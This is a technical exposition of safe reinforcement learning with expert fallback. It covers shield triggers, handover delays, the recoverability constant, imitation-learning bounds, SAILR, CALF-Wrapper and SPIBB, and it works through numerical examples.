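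Even with a perfect model, the inductive rule lets the learned policy go right up to the boundary of R. Jin and colleagues point out that the system may then oscillate along the boundary, or get stuck and never finish its task. For example, a robot might keep heading for a closed gate while the backup keeps turning it away, so it stays safe but never reaches its goal. They propose checking N steps ahead. If the learned policy's plan fails the check, the system simulates how the shield would alter the coming steps, re-estimates the value of each action with those changes, and chooses from the new estimates. The system still runs only verified actions, so the safety proof holds. In their grid-world experiments, looking a few steps ahead could be enough to find the best path.

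Cao and colleagues make the handover gradual instead. Their system executes (1 − λ) times the learned command plus λ times the safe one, with λ rising from 0 to 1 as the risk grows. This gives smoother motion and lets the learned policy keep learning during an intervention. But the average of two safe commands can be unsafe. If one policy passes the post on the left and the other passes it on the right, the average can steer into it. They derive λ by assuming that the safety margin changes roughly linearly between the two commands. That assumption fails at the post, so such a system would still need a hard trigger there, which their design allows.

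### Braking distance and handover delay

In the example of the car and the wall, the car's stopping distance determines how early the trigger has to fire. A car travelling at speed v, with brakes that decelerate it at b, needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and 5 m/s², that is 400/10 = 40 metres. If the backup is an automatic brake that acts at once, it can stop the car at that speed from any point at least 40 metres from the wall, so the trigger need not fire until the next step would bring the car closer than that.

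A remote operator can't act at once. If she needs two seconds to take control and the car keeps its speed, it travels another 40 metres before she can brake, so the trigger must fire 80 metres from the wall. If it fires at 60 metres, she gets control with 20 metres left, and the car hits the wall at about 14 m/s (51 km/h) even if she brakes perfectly. The trip record would show that the operator was in control when the car crashed. Fisac and colleagues remark that handing an aircraft over to a pilot is notoriously likely to cause accidents.

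The delay accounts for an even larger share of the stopping distance at low speeds, because braking distance falls with the square of the speed, while the distance covered during the delay falls only in proportion to it. At 10 m/s the car travels 20 metres during the handover and needs another 10 metres to brake. The range of the sensors limits the safe speed. If they detect the wall only from 60 metres away, the car has to stay below about 16.5 m/s, compared with 24.5 m/s if the brake acted at once.

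The stopping distance also depends on what the car does while it waits. If the learned policy accelerates at 2 m/s² during the two seconds, the car covers 44 metres, reaches 24 m/s and then needs 57.6 metres to stop, which is about 102 metres in all. A guarantee that holds for any learned policy has to assume the worst action available. Engineers can avoid this problem by making the car brake automatically as soon as it calls for help. It then stops within 40 metres whether or not anybody answers. The safety proof now treats the automatic brake as the expert, and the human operator only has to be good at continuing the trip.

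The general rule for a delay of up to k steps follows the same reasoning. Start with R_0 = R. Let R_{j+1} contain those states in R from which every action the system might take while waiting leads only to states in R_j. The set R_k then contains the states from which the system is certain to remain recoverable for k more steps. The trigger calls the expert unless

F(s, a) ⊆ R_k.

The system is still in R_k when the expert is called, and it is in R when the expert takes over at most k steps later.

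k has to cover the slowest response, and the average can be a poor guide to that. If requests pile up, as they did during the San Francisco power cut, a delay of seconds can turn into minutes. R_k may then be empty for a moving vehicle that doesn't brake by itself.

### The cost of one wrong action

A crash either happens or it doesn't, but a loss of return can be large or small. Researchers measure how well an expert can make up for mistakes with the recoverability constant u, the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert acts afterwards:

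V_E(s) − Q_E(s, a) ≤ u for every state s and action a.

On the path along the top of a wall, u is about 99 points, because one slip ends all further reward. On a path beside a low kerb, where the operator loses only 2 points in getting the robot back, u is 2. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) uses the same constant for teachers who act partly at random, and bounds a variance term for that randomness by u²H.

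The constant became important because of a problem in imitation learning, where a policy is trained to copy an expert's recorded actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that small errors compound, and their bound on the loss grows with the square of the trip length H. Suppose the copy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step along the expert's usual route. After its first mistake, it may be somewhere the expert never went, where its training doesn't show it what to do, and it may earn nothing from then on. If each step earns a reward of up to 1, a first mistake at step t loses at most about H − t points. Multiplying each of these losses by ε and adding them up gives an expected loss of at most about εH²/2. For H = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is 50 points out of 100, and doubling the length of the trip quadruples it.

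*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), the paper that introduced DAgger, contains a theorem that replaces one factor of H with u. If the learned policy makes mistakes at a rate ε in the states that it visits itself, then

J(π_E) − J(π_L) ≤ uHε.

This follows from the performance difference lemma when the expert always takes the same action in the same state. The two policies differ on εH steps on average. Each of those steps adds at most u to the gap, and the other steps add nothing. The possible loss falls from 50 points to 2 when u = 2, but it is 99 when u = 99, which is no improvement. According to the paper, u can grow in proportion to H in the worst case, but in many tasks it stays constant or grows more slowly.

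Besides a small u, the theorem needs a low error rate in the states the learned policy itself reaches, so it relies on a different kind of training from copying recordings of the expert. In Ross and Bagnell's forward training, each time step has its own policy, trained on the states that the policies for earlier steps lead to. A policy that has only copied recordings may go wrong once and then keep making mistakes at every step, losing up to u each time. The expert could have recovered with little loss, but she can take over only if the deployed system includes a fallback to her.

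The same substitution improves the bound for triggers that compare actions. One of its two factors of 1/(1 − γ) stood for the most that a different action could cost later on. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, u can replace it:

J(π_C) ≥ J(π_E) − p̄u/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99, with 1 per cent disagreement and u = 2, the possible loss falls from 100 points to 2. So a similarity trigger may be adequate where the expert can easily recover from a mistake, such as beside a low kerb, but useless where it can't, such as on top of a wall.

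The constant also limits the loss from a delayed handover. On each call, the learned policy stays in control for up to k steps, counting the one that set off the trigger. By the lemma, each step loses at most u points, so a call loses at most ku. With u = 0.1 and a delay of 20 steps, that is at most 2 points per call. In the wall example, a delay of one step can lose 99 points.

More recent work has revised the comparison between copying the expert and asking her. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, start from a result on behaviour cloning, the standard way to copy recordings. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and her policy is one of B candidates, cloning from N recorded trips loses at most about R_max log(B)/N, where R_max is the largest possible return. This bound has no factor of H², and in general no interactive method can improve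 on it when data is measured in whole trips.

Li and Zhang count single answers instead. Their method, STAGGER, runs the current policy, picks one state from the trip at random, asks the expert what she would do there and updates the policy immediately. After N queries the loss is at most about uH log B/N. Their printed definition of u has the sign reversed, so it limits how far an action can beat the expert, but the theorem requires the version given above. If a query takes C times as much effort as one recorded step, asking has the better guarantee when C is well below R_max/u, which is 50 when the largest return is 100 and u = 2. In tests on four simulated robot tasks with trips of 1,000 steps, STAGGER matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labelled states, though the gains were smaller on the easier ones.

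### Limiting the added danger

In many tasks, no backup is safe from every state, and nobody can compute R exactly. SAILR, the method of Wagener and colleagues, instead limits the added danger of each action, using the threshold η described earlier. It assumes that the designers know which states are unsafe, and that a system that enters one stays there and earns nothing more. The backup needs to be safe only when it runs from the start of a trip, and it doesn't need to earn a good return. The designers don't need to know the dynamics or the rewards in advance.

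The trigger relies on an estimate D(s, a) of the probability of a crash if the system takes action a and the backup acts afterwards. As before, later crashes count for less. Let D(s) be the average of this estimate over the backup's own actions, with D = 1 for a crash. Wagener and colleagues call the trigger σ-admissible if, for every safe state and every action,

D(s, a) + σ ≥ γE[D(s′)].

The estimate for an action may therefore be at most σ lower than the danger expected one step later. An estimate can be much too high and still satisfy this condition with σ = 0. The condition allows consistent pessimism, whereas the error limits for return estimates applied in both directions.

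The first bound extends the earlier one to estimates of this kind. Admissibility and the threshold together keep the expected danger, discounted by γ, from rising by more than σ + η per step. Adding up the steps gives

P_C(crash) ≤ D(s_0) + (σ + η)/(1 − γ).

The reasoning is the same as in the inductive argument, except that the danger may rise slightly at each step instead of staying at zero. A pessimistic estimate weakens the guarantee, because the guarantee depends on D(s_0), the estimated danger at the start of the trip. If the backup crashes once in 10,000 trips but the estimate is 1 in 100, the guarantee is no better than 1 in 100.

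Wagener and colleagues describe several ways to build admissible triggers. If several backups are available, designers can use the lowest danger estimate among them for each action. They can also plan ahead with an accurate model, which multiplies σ by γ^k for k steps of planning. At γ = 0.99, ten steps reduce σ by only about 10 per cent.

The second result covers the learned policy after the backup has gone. During training, SAILR treats every intervention as the end of the trip, with a reward of −1, so the learned policy has a reason to stop proposing actions that the trigger would block. Suppose training gets within ε points of the best possible score in this modified task. The learned policy alone then has a crash probability of at most

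D(s_0) + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε.

The learned policy's return is at most 2P/(1 − γ) + ε below that of any other policy, where P is the probability that the other policy would have triggered an intervention, with later interventions counting for less. If P is 1 per cent for the best policy and γ = 0.99, the first term is 2 points.

The crash bound is useful only if ε is very small. Returns can reach 100 at γ = 0.99, so a policy that falls short of the best by 1 per cent of this range has ε = 1, and the bound on its crash probability exceeds 1. Raising the crash penalty from 1 to K reduces the last term in the crash bound from ε to ε/K, but increases the bound on lost return to (K + 1/(1 − γ))P + ε. With K = 100, the last term in the crash bound is a hundred times smaller and the term in P roughly doubles, if training still gets equally close to the best score.

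The guarantee for the learned policy alone also requires that the trigger allow at least one action in every state. SAILR's trigger always does, because the least dangerous action can't be more dangerous than the backup's average. Wagener and colleagues also tried a cruder trigger on the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot that earned rewards for speed and had to keep one part of its body within a certain range of heights. This trigger predicted the height after the next action and called a backup that reset the robot if the height was close to the limits. There were no violations in training, but the learned policy was consistently unsafe by itself. Wagener and colleagues think the likely reason is that the trigger blocked every action in some states. A policy can then gain reward by running fast into such a state, even with the penalty at the end. In deployment there is no reset to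 prevent the violation that follows. Policies trained with a trigger that planned several steps ahead were consistently safe without it.

### Reaching the goal in the end

CALF-Wrapper, the method behind the goal-reaching guarantee of Malaniya and colleagues, decides when to hand over using an estimate of how much reward the learned policy would collect from the current state. This estimate is a by-product of training. The method uses no model of the dynamics and no estimate of danger.

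The wrapper stores a benchmark, which starts as the estimate for the starting state. At each step outside the goal region, the learned policy acts if the current estimate beats the benchmark by at least ν, and that estimate becomes the new benchmark. If it doesn't, the learned policy may still act, with a probability that falls towards zero over the episode. Otherwise the fallback acts. By default, the fallback also takes every step inside the goal region.

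The proof counts the learned policy's steps. The estimate has an upper limit, and each improvement raises the benchmark by at least ν, so only finitely many improvements are possible. The fading probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the learned policy also gets only finitely many steps by chance. After its last step, the fallback chooses every action. By assumption, the fallback reaches the goal from every state with at least a certain probability, so it doesn't matter where the learned policy left the system or how accurate the estimates were.

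The assumption about every state is strong because it requires the fallback to be able to recover from almost any action the learned policy takes. This is reasonable for a pendulum, which a controller can swing up again from any position, but it would be false for a robot near an open stairwell.

The count also does little to limit the time taken to reach the goal. On one of the test tasks, the estimate could not exceed 50 and the margin was 0.05, so the benchmark could rise 1,000 times from a starting estimate of 0. A trial lasted only 1,000 steps, so the theorem would allow the learned policy to act at every step. Malaniya and colleagues prove a second theorem that bounds the time to reach the goal, but it needs stronger assumptions, including a limit on how slowly the fallback approaches the goal.

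The same argument can't rule out accidents along the way. A trip can still reach the goal after a limited number of bad steps if the fallback can make up for them, because reaching the goal depends only on how the trip ends. But later steps can't undo a collision, so ruling out collisions requires a check on every step.

The return also depends on every step, and the wrapper doesn't protect it either. Malaniya and colleagues tested the wrapper in four simulated environments, with learned policies taken from early and late stages of training. The table gives average returns over 100 trials for the Guarded setting, which aims to give the learned policy at least about a tenth of the steps. All of these trials ended in the goal region.

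| Task | Fallback alone | Fallback with a weak learned policy | Fallback with a strong learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing a pendulum upright | −373 | −376 | −203 |
| Swing up a pole on a moving cart | −763 | −614 | −481 |
| Steer an underwater vehicle to an exit, avoiding a contaminated zone | −660 | −1,889 | −498 |
| Collect a moving treasure on the way to a goal | −30 | −116 | 33 |

With the weak policy, the underwater vehicle always reached the exit but lost almost three times as many points as the fallback alone, presumably by passing through the contaminated zone. Malaniya and colleagues compared the wrapper with the fallback in 24 combinations of task and setting. With weak learned policies, the wrapper's return was significantly lower than the fallback's in 15 of them and higher in only one. With strong learned policies, it was higher in 23. Even with strong policies, the fallback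 took more than 80 per cent of the steps in three of the four tasks under the Guarded setting, so the perfect record of reaching the goal is due in large part to the fallback.

A high return also isn't evidence that a trial reached the goal. On the treasure task with a strong learned policy, a setting that gave the policy more of the steps kept the average return at about 34 but cut the share of trials that ended at the goal from 98 to 6 per cent. The theorem still holds, because it concerns what happens eventually and the trials stopped after 1,000 steps, but that is little help when the goal must be reached within a limited time.

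Malaniya and colleagues also added random errors of up to 200 times the margin ν to the estimates, using a stricter setting with no chance steps. Every trial still reached the goal, but the average return on the treasure task fell from 23 to −22, close to the fallback's own −30.

### Why a recoverable set does not protect the return

The inductive argument can give a lower bound on the return, but the expert may still earn much less than she would have earned alone. For this bound, R contains the states in which the expert value is at least some number c. If every handover happens in such a state and the expert finishes the trip, she earns at least c on average after the handover. With c = 0.4, for example, the rule permits the shortcut to the ledge.

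Raising c to 0.9 would block the shortcut, but also ordinary trips. The expert value falls even when everything goes well, because points the robot has already earned are no longer part of its future return. Near the end of a perfect trip, there may be almost nothing left to earn. A fixed threshold can't distinguish this drop from a real loss, but the expert advantage can, because it also counts the reward for the step.

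## When the expert's demonstrations leave states uncovered

The triggers described so far rely on estimates of future return or of danger. If engineers have recorded N trips by the operator, a much simpler trigger only has to check whether the current state appears in the recordings. If so, the robot does what she did there; otherwise, it calls her.

The weak point is coverage, the share of the expert's visitation distribution that falls on recorded states. No finite set of recordings contains everything that can happen on a delivery route, so some states the expert can visit will always be missing.

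### Copying the expert and calling her everywhere else

If the operator is deterministic (she always takes the same action in the same state) and the robot recognises every state correctly, the combined policy takes her action everywhere. In recorded states the action comes from the recordings, and in other states it comes from her directly. The combined policy is therefore identical to hers, so it is no worse than the expert in any of the three senses, however few recordings there are, though poor coverage takes up more of her time.

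The amount of time is easy to bound. Let p be the probability that she is in state s at step t of a trip. The robot has to call her there if its own trip reaches s at step t and none of the N recorded trips did, which has probability

p(1 − p)^N.

This is small if p is large, because the recordings then almost certainly include the state. It is also small if p is tiny, because the robot hardly ever gets there. Since 1 − p is at most e^(−p), the product is at most pe^(−Np), which peaks at p = 1/N with the value 1/(eN). Adding up over |S| states and H steps gives

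expected calls per trip ≤ |S|H/(eN).

With 1,000 states, trips of 100 steps and 10,000 recordings, the bound is about 3.7 calls per trip. Doubling the number of recordings would halve it. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) prove the same bound with the slightly larger constant 4/9 in place of 1/e. Both versions average over all the sets of recordings the engineers might have collected, and an unlucky set could leave more states uncovered. The paper also proves that, with 95 per cent confidence, the engineers' actual set leads to no more than about 12 calls per trip on average.

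The calculation treats the same place at two different steps as two states, because the operator's choice may depend on how much time is left. If her choice doesn't depend on the time left, a recording from any step is enough, and the robot can reuse her answer for the rest of the trip, so it calls at most once per missing state. The same argument, with p as the chance that she visits the state at all, gives |S|/(eN), or one call in about 27 trips.

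The robot hands control to the expert only in places she would have reached on her own. A learned policy that drives differently from her may hand over control in a place where she has never had to drive.

### What copying costs when nobody answers

Without an operator to call, the robot has to guess in unrecorded states. Rajaraman and colleagues show that copying a deterministic expert then loses at most on the order of |S|H²/N points, if each step earns between 0 and 1. The extra factor of H appears because a wrong guess where the robot would have called may lose it the points for the rest of the trip. In the example, 3.7 calls at up to 100 points each come to about 370 points. A whole trip can earn at most 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. Reducing the bound to one point would take about 3.7 million recordings.

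They also prove that no learning method can avoid this loss in general. In their worst case, the expert's action in each state earns one point and moves the robot to a new state drawn at random. Any other action leads to a dead end with no further reward. One state is very common, and nearly all the others have probability 1/(N + 1) each. In the running example, the robot then has about a 3.7 per cent chance at every step of meeting a state missing from the recordings. If there are so many actions that a guess is almost always wrong, a robot that copies without fallback earns about 26 points out of 100. With the operator on call, it earns all 100 and calls her about 3.7 times, which is almost exactly the upper bound.

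This result applies even to a learner that can ask the expert questions during its N training trips, as DAgger does. After training, the learner can no longer ask the expert, and it will still reach states that never came up in training. The result does not apply to fallback, because the robot can ask the expert when it reaches such a state.

Li and Zhang start from the cloning bound R_max log(B)/N, where B is the number of candidate policies. This bound also grows as H² if the expert's action can differ at every step. A policy is then a table with |S|H entries, so log B is |S|H times the logarithm of the number of actions, and R_max = H adds the second factor of H. If her action doesn't depend on the step, the table has only |S| entries and one factor of H disappears. Copying without fallback then loses at most |S|H/(eN), or 3.7 points in the example, so the case for keeping an operator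 on call is much weaker.

### Random experts and states that never repeat

Now suppose the operator isn't deterministic. At a certain corner, she turns safely 99 times in 100 and otherwise makes a turn that ends in a crash. If the robot always repeats the first action recorded at that corner, it will crash there every time for one in a hundred possible sets of recordings, and never for the rest. Averaged over all these sets, its crash rate is the same as hers.

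Rajaraman and colleagues prove more generally that a policy has exactly the expert's return, averaged over all possible recordings, if it repeats the first recorded action in recorded states and samples an action from the expert in all others. But the engineers have only one set of recordings, which every robot in the fleet uses, and the policy built from that set may do worse than the expert. Choosing actions at their recorded frequencies is safer when there are many recordings of the corner, because the robot will then make the bad turn about as rarely as the expert does. If the corner was recorded only once, both methods repeat the same action.

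The result also depends on counting the step number as part of the state. Suppose the operator at a quiet crossing waits or goes with equal probability at each step, so she crosses in two steps on average. If the first recorded action is to wait, a robot that ignores the step number waits forever. Including the step number makes the robot look up a new action at each step, so its average crossing time matches hers, but there are H times as many states to cover.

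Camera images cause a different problem. No two are identical, so every state is new and the robot calls the operator at every step. The guarantee still holds, but she ends up doing all the driving. To be useful, the system has to treat similar images as the same state, and some of the matches will be wrong. If an image of the glass shelter matches a recording of open pavement, the robot drives on without calling her.

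### Stopping outside the expert's states

Sometimes the only fallback is to stop. Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo′ States Mo′ Problems*, study stopping as a way to speed up training. They choose a set of allowed states based on where an expert goes and train a reinforcement learning algorithm inside it. If the learner leaves the set, the episode ends and it earns no more reward. A supervisor with a stop button can enforce the set, or the system can build it from recordings of the expert's states, so a video without her commands is enough.

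Their first theorem covers a set that contains every state the expert ever visits. The best policy for the task with stops then does no worse than the expert in the real environment. The proof has three short steps:

1. The expert never leaves the set, so the stops don't affect her return.
2. The best policy for the task with stops earns at least as much there as she does.
3. Removing the stops can't lower that policy's return, because rewards are never negative.

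The last step matters when designing rewards. If the robot lost a point for every minute of delay, it might improve its score by leaving the set at once, because stopping would end the penalties.

If some of the expert's states are missing, the best policy can fall short of her. Let h(s) be the hitting probability of a state, which is the chance that she visits it at least once in a trip. With rewards between 0 and 1, Ainsworth and colleagues prove that

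J(π_E) − J(best policy with stops) ≤ H · Σ h(s),

where the sum runs over the missing states. The expert's trips that stay inside the set earn what they earned before. A trip that leaves it loses at most H points, and the chance of leaving is at most the sum of the hitting probabilities. With H = 100 and twenty missing states that she visits on one trip in a thousand each, the loss is at most 2 points.

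The bound can be much too high. If the twenty states form a single side street, and she always drives its full length, only one trip in a thousand leaves the set and the loss is at most 0.1 points. The bound counts that trip twenty times, once for each state. It also assumes that every lost trip would have earned the full 100 points, although Ainsworth and colleagues point out that trips through rare states are often poor anyway.

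Hitting probabilities have no useful meaning when states vary continuously, so another version of the bound uses the expert's visitation distribution. The loss is at most H² times the share of her time she spends in states missing from the demonstrations. This bound is again 2 points if she passes through each of the twenty states in a single step, but rises to 20 if she spends ten steps in each whenever she gets there.

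### How many recordings the theorem needs

In practice, nobody knows the hitting probabilities. Ainsworth and colleagues estimate each one as the share of n recorded trips that visit the state. They then remove the states with the lowest estimates, as long as the removed estimates add up to no more than an allowance ξ. For any ε above zero, the loss is at most

(ξ + ε)H

with probability at least 1 − |S|exp(−2ε²n/|S|²).

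This guarantee is very weak. With only 100 states, an error ε of 0.01 and 95 per cent confidence, n must be at least 100² · ln(2,000)/(2 · 0.01²), or about 380 million recorded trips. A fleet making 1,000 trips a day would take more than a thousand years to record them.

This number is so large mostly because the proof requires the estimate for every state to be accurate to within ε/|S|, or 0.0001 here, and uses an inequality that treats rare events as if they were as hard to estimate as common ones. If the engineers keep every state that appears in the recordings, so that ξ = 0, the counting argument for calls shows that the hitting probabilities of the missing states add up to at most |S|/(en) on average. If that average is at most 0.0005, the actual sum exceeds 0.01 with a probability of at most 5 per cent. About 74,000 trips are enough to bring the average that low, roughly 5,000 times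 fewer than the proof requires.

In experiments, the method needed even fewer demonstrations. Ainsworth and colleagues tested it on a version of FrozenLake, a small grid of ice with holes in it. Each move goes in one of three directions with equal probability, reaching the goal earns one point, and an agent that falls into a hole has a 1 per cent chance of climbing out at each step. They used the optimal policy as the expert and removed the half of the states that it was least likely to visit, ending the attempt if the agent entered one. Two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and actor-critic, then learned far faster and ended up only slightly worse. Removing still more states eventually cut off the routes to the goal. About ten recorded trips were enough to build a very good set of states to keep, and sets based on deliberately worsened experts also worked well.

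The researchers had to solve the whole task first to obtain the optimal policy, and the gain in speed does not account for that work. The same is true of their tests on two continuous tasks, a pendulum and the half-cheetah, where they took the best of several policies trained without stops and limited each state variable to the range that policy had covered. New learners trained within these limits improved faster and more consistently. Without the stops, many simulated cheetahs flipped over and learned to scoot along instead of running.

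### The best policy is not the learned policy

These theorems compare the expert with the best policy for the task with stops, but training may not find that policy. A half-trained policy could leave the set at the third step of every trip and earn no more than 3 points without contradicting the theorems. Ainsworth and colleagues therefore split the total regret into the gap between the best policies with and without stops, and the ordinary regret from learning inside the set. A smaller set widens the gap but reduces the regret from learning, which is typically proportional to the square of the number of states.

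A policy can also fail without leaving the set. Every trip starts in an allowed state, so the system never stops a robot that stays there. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest using a separate set for each time step, which would catch such a robot after a few steps but takes up to H times as much memory. Alternatively, the system can end the episode when the robot has visited a state more often than the expert's recordings allow.

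### If the expert takes over instead

The effect of missing states changes if leaving the set hands control to the expert for the rest of the trip. The robot then earns the expert value of the state it has reached, where a stop would have earned nothing. A policy that drives exactly like the operator earns her full return even if states are missing, because she simply carries on from the edge of the set. The best policy with takeover must do at least as well, so

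J(best policy with takeover) ≥ J(π_E),

with no term for missing states. The twenty missing states could cost 2 points per trip with a stop. With a takeover they cost nothing in return, and a robot that drives like the operator calls her on at most one trip in fifty. As with exact copying, the price of poor coverage is her time.

This guarantee still applies only to the best policy. Suppose the allowed set includes the fork, which the operator passes every day, but not the ledge. A learned policy that takes the shortcut earns nothing if the robot stops at the ledge and 0.4 if the operator takes over there, both worse than the 0.9 for taking the road. If the robot acts as the operator would until a single wrong action takes it out of the set, the takeover limits the loss to the recoverability constant u. Beside a low kerb, u is 2 points, while a robot that stops could lose everything it would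 have earned on the rest of the trip.

Takeover also weakens the learner's incentive to stay inside the set. At the fork, the expert's rescue reduces the loss from taking the shortcut from 0.9 points to 0.5. Where she can recover without losing any reward, training won't discourage the robot from wandering off and using up her time. A penalty just before each takeover, like the one Xue and colleagues use, restores some of the incentive.

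A takeover trigger that checks only where the robot is can't detect bad actions inside the set of states the demonstrations cover. For example, a robot could circle a familiar block all afternoon without the expert taking over. By the performance difference lemma, each lap adds a negative expert advantage to the difference between the policy's return and the expert's. The policy must therefore copy the expert inside the set or pass a check on its actions as well.

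### Keeping the expert's behaviour where data are few

A policy that only copies the expert cannot improve on it. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) present SPIBB, a method that starts from the baseline, which is the policy that produced the recordings and here is the expert. SPIBB lets the new policy depart from the expert only where the recordings are good enough to judge the alternatives.

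SPIBB counts how often each action appears in each state of the recordings. If the count is below a threshold N∧, the new policy keeps the expert's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold. Suppose that at a junction the operator goes left 50 per cent of the time, straight on 30 per cent and right 20 per cent, and that the recordings contain too few right turns to meet the threshold. The new policy still turns right 20 per cent of the time. It gives the other 80 per cent to left or straight on, whichever has the higher estimated value.

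The system stores the expert's action probabilities, so nobody has to be on call. The same rule would work with a live operator whose probabilities are unknown. The robot would ask what she would do, follow her if that action is poorly recorded, and otherwise take the best well-recorded action. It would choose each action with the same probability as it does using the stored probabilities, but it would have to ask in every state where she might choose a poorly recorded action.

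One recording is enough to copy a deterministic expert. Improving on her takes many more, because the results of an action vary and a single good result may be luck. Laroche and colleagues tested ordinary learning from recordings on a grid of 25 squares, where the expert earned 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Over 100,000 runs, each with fresh recordings, ordinary learning beat the expert on average but fairly often produced disastrous policies, sometimes even from very large sets of recordings. The expert took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice, and the learned policies favoured those that had turned out well by luck. SPIBB kept the average of the worst 1 per cent of runs at or above the expert's level, except with a low threshold and very few recordings.

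SPIBB also comes with a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π_new) ≥ J(π_E) − (4V_max/(1 − γ)) · √((2/N∧) ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ)) + G.

V_max is the largest possible return, |A| is the number of actions, and G is how much better the new policy performs than the expert in a model built from the recordings. The printed theorem has the logarithm outside the square root, but *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) gives the form used here. Engineers choose the threshold. A higher threshold strengthens the guarantee but lets the policy change fewer actions.

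At the thresholds people use, the guarantee is empty. Laroche and colleagues also tested SPIBB on randomly generated tasks with 50 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and a maximum return of 1, with N∧ set to 10. With δ = 0.05, the formula permits a loss of about 236 minus G, though no policy can earn more than 1. Reducing the permitted loss to 0.1 would require about 56 million recordings of every action that the policy changes. SPIBB still did well in these tasks. When the expert was very good, it was the only method tested whose worst runs stayed close to her level. When she was poor and there were few recordings, SPIBB was too cautious and ordinary learning did better.

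Laroche and colleagues also tested SPIBB on a simulated helicopter, where states don't repeat. They replaced the counts with a measure of similarity, so that a recording of the same action in a nearby state counts as a fraction of a recording. On average, a standard deep learning method did worse than the expert and SPIBB did better. With thresholds of 8 or more, SPIBB also improved the worst tenth of runs. The guarantee doesn't extend to these approximate counts. *Deep SPI* (2025) notes that standard methods of this kind don't consider learned representations of states, and proposes an extension based on learned models of the environment.

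### Later versions of SPIBB

Several later papers reduce the amount of data the guarantee needs. Wienhöft and colleagues observe that any random event with many outcomes is equivalent to a chain of events with two outcomes each. They use this only in the proof, so the algorithm stays the same. The number of recordings needed per action then grows logarithmically with the number of states rather than linearly. For the 50-state tasks, the requirement falls from 56 million to about 20 million, and with 1,000 states it would be about 33 times lower.

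Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, pool recordings from different states that have the same probabilities. If a wheel is equally likely to slip on every wet pavement, recordings from one street help estimate the chance of slipping on all the others. In their tests, pooling recordings and discarding actions that can't be part of the best policy together improved data efficiency by several orders of magnitude. With pooling, the guarantee depends on the engineers correctly identifying which states share probabilities. If cobbles are more slippery than asphalt, pooling the two gives a wrong estimate for both.

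*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) describes a method closer to a trigger in the sense used so far. The method recommends changes at selected states, called decision points, and defers to the original policy everywhere else.

Relaxing the rule has proved risky. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi and colleagues, 2019) lets the policy change poorly recorded actions a little, by an amount that depends on how uncertain they are. Its proof assumes that uncertainty can't grow too fast from one step to the next. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) shows that this assumption can fail in a very simple task. If one action leads to n end states with equal probability, each end state gets only about 1/n of the recordings, so the uncertainty there is about √n times as large. At γ = 0.95,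 two end states are enough to break the assumption. Scholl and colleagues repaired the method and proved the new version safe, but its bound, too, is useful only with huge amounts of data. A heuristic version performed best in their tests. Laroche and colleagues similarly found that a variant of SPIBB with no guarantee, which may lower the probability of a poorly recorded action but not raise it, was safer in most of their experiments than the version with a guarantee.

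All of these guarantees are relative to the expert. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) object that SPIBB assumes its baseline is safe. They add a shield computed from the same recordings. For each action, they compute a range of probabilities for every possible next state, with wider ranges where there are fewer recordings. They assume the worst probabilities within those ranges and block any action after which the chance of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state would be too low. The engineers have to know which states are unsafe and which transitions can occur. The shield also applies to the expert's actions, so the guarantee on return is relative to the shielded expert, whose return may be lower than the original expert's.

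In tests on four tasks, the shield helped most when recordings were scarce. In a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states, the worst 1 per cent of shielded runs did better than the average run without a shield. The experts were deliberately bad, with at least half of their behaviour random, so the tests show what a shield can do when the baseline isn't safe. On FrozenLake with few recordings, the shielded policies avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

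The shield limits the chance of failure from the current state onwards, without counting risks the robot has already taken. Suppose the limit is 20 per cent, as it was in three of the four tasks. In some state, one action leads safely to the target, while another has a 10 per cent chance of a fall and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. The shield allows the second action because the robot could still take the safe one next time. A policy that keeps choosing the second action has about a 65 per cent chance of falling within ten tries.

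## When the expert takes over in states it does not know

A learned policy that doesn't simply copy the operator tends to call her when its own driving has gone wrong. The operator slows down before blind corners, so she rarely has to brake hard just after one, and may not have done so in 10,000 trips. A policy that takes corners fast will repeatedly hand her control when she has to brake that way.

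An expert's record on her own trips is weak evidence of how she will do in states she does not know. Suppose she completes 99 per cent of those trips, and a certain kind of state comes up on 2 per cent of them. All her failures could have happened in that state, so she might fail there half the time. If the state comes up on 1 per cent of her trips or fewer, she might fail there every time. Peng and colleagues' bound on accidents assumes an expert who is nearly always safe in every state, and an average success rate cannot establish that.

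### A 99 per cent record and 60 per cent of handovers

Suppose this operator completes only 60 per cent of the trips that the robot hands to her. To be generous to the learned policy, suppose also that it completes every trip on which it doesn't call her. If it hands over on a share h of trips, the combination completes

(1 − h) + 0.6h = 1 − 0.4h

of them. The last column of the table gives the success rate she would need at handover for the combination to match her own 99 per cent.

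| Trips with a handover | Trips completed by the combination | Success at handover needed to match her |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 0% |
| 2.5% | 99.0% | 60% |
| 5% | 98.0% | 80% |
| 10% | 96.0% | 90% |
| 20% | 92.0% | 95% |

The combination does better than the operator alone when handovers occur on fewer than 2.5 per cent of trips, and worse above that. If the learned policy also fails on 0.5 per cent of the trips it finishes alone, the limit drops to about 1.3 per cent. An engineer who assumed that the operator succeeds at 99 per cent of handovers would predict a success rate of at least 99.8 per cent in every row.

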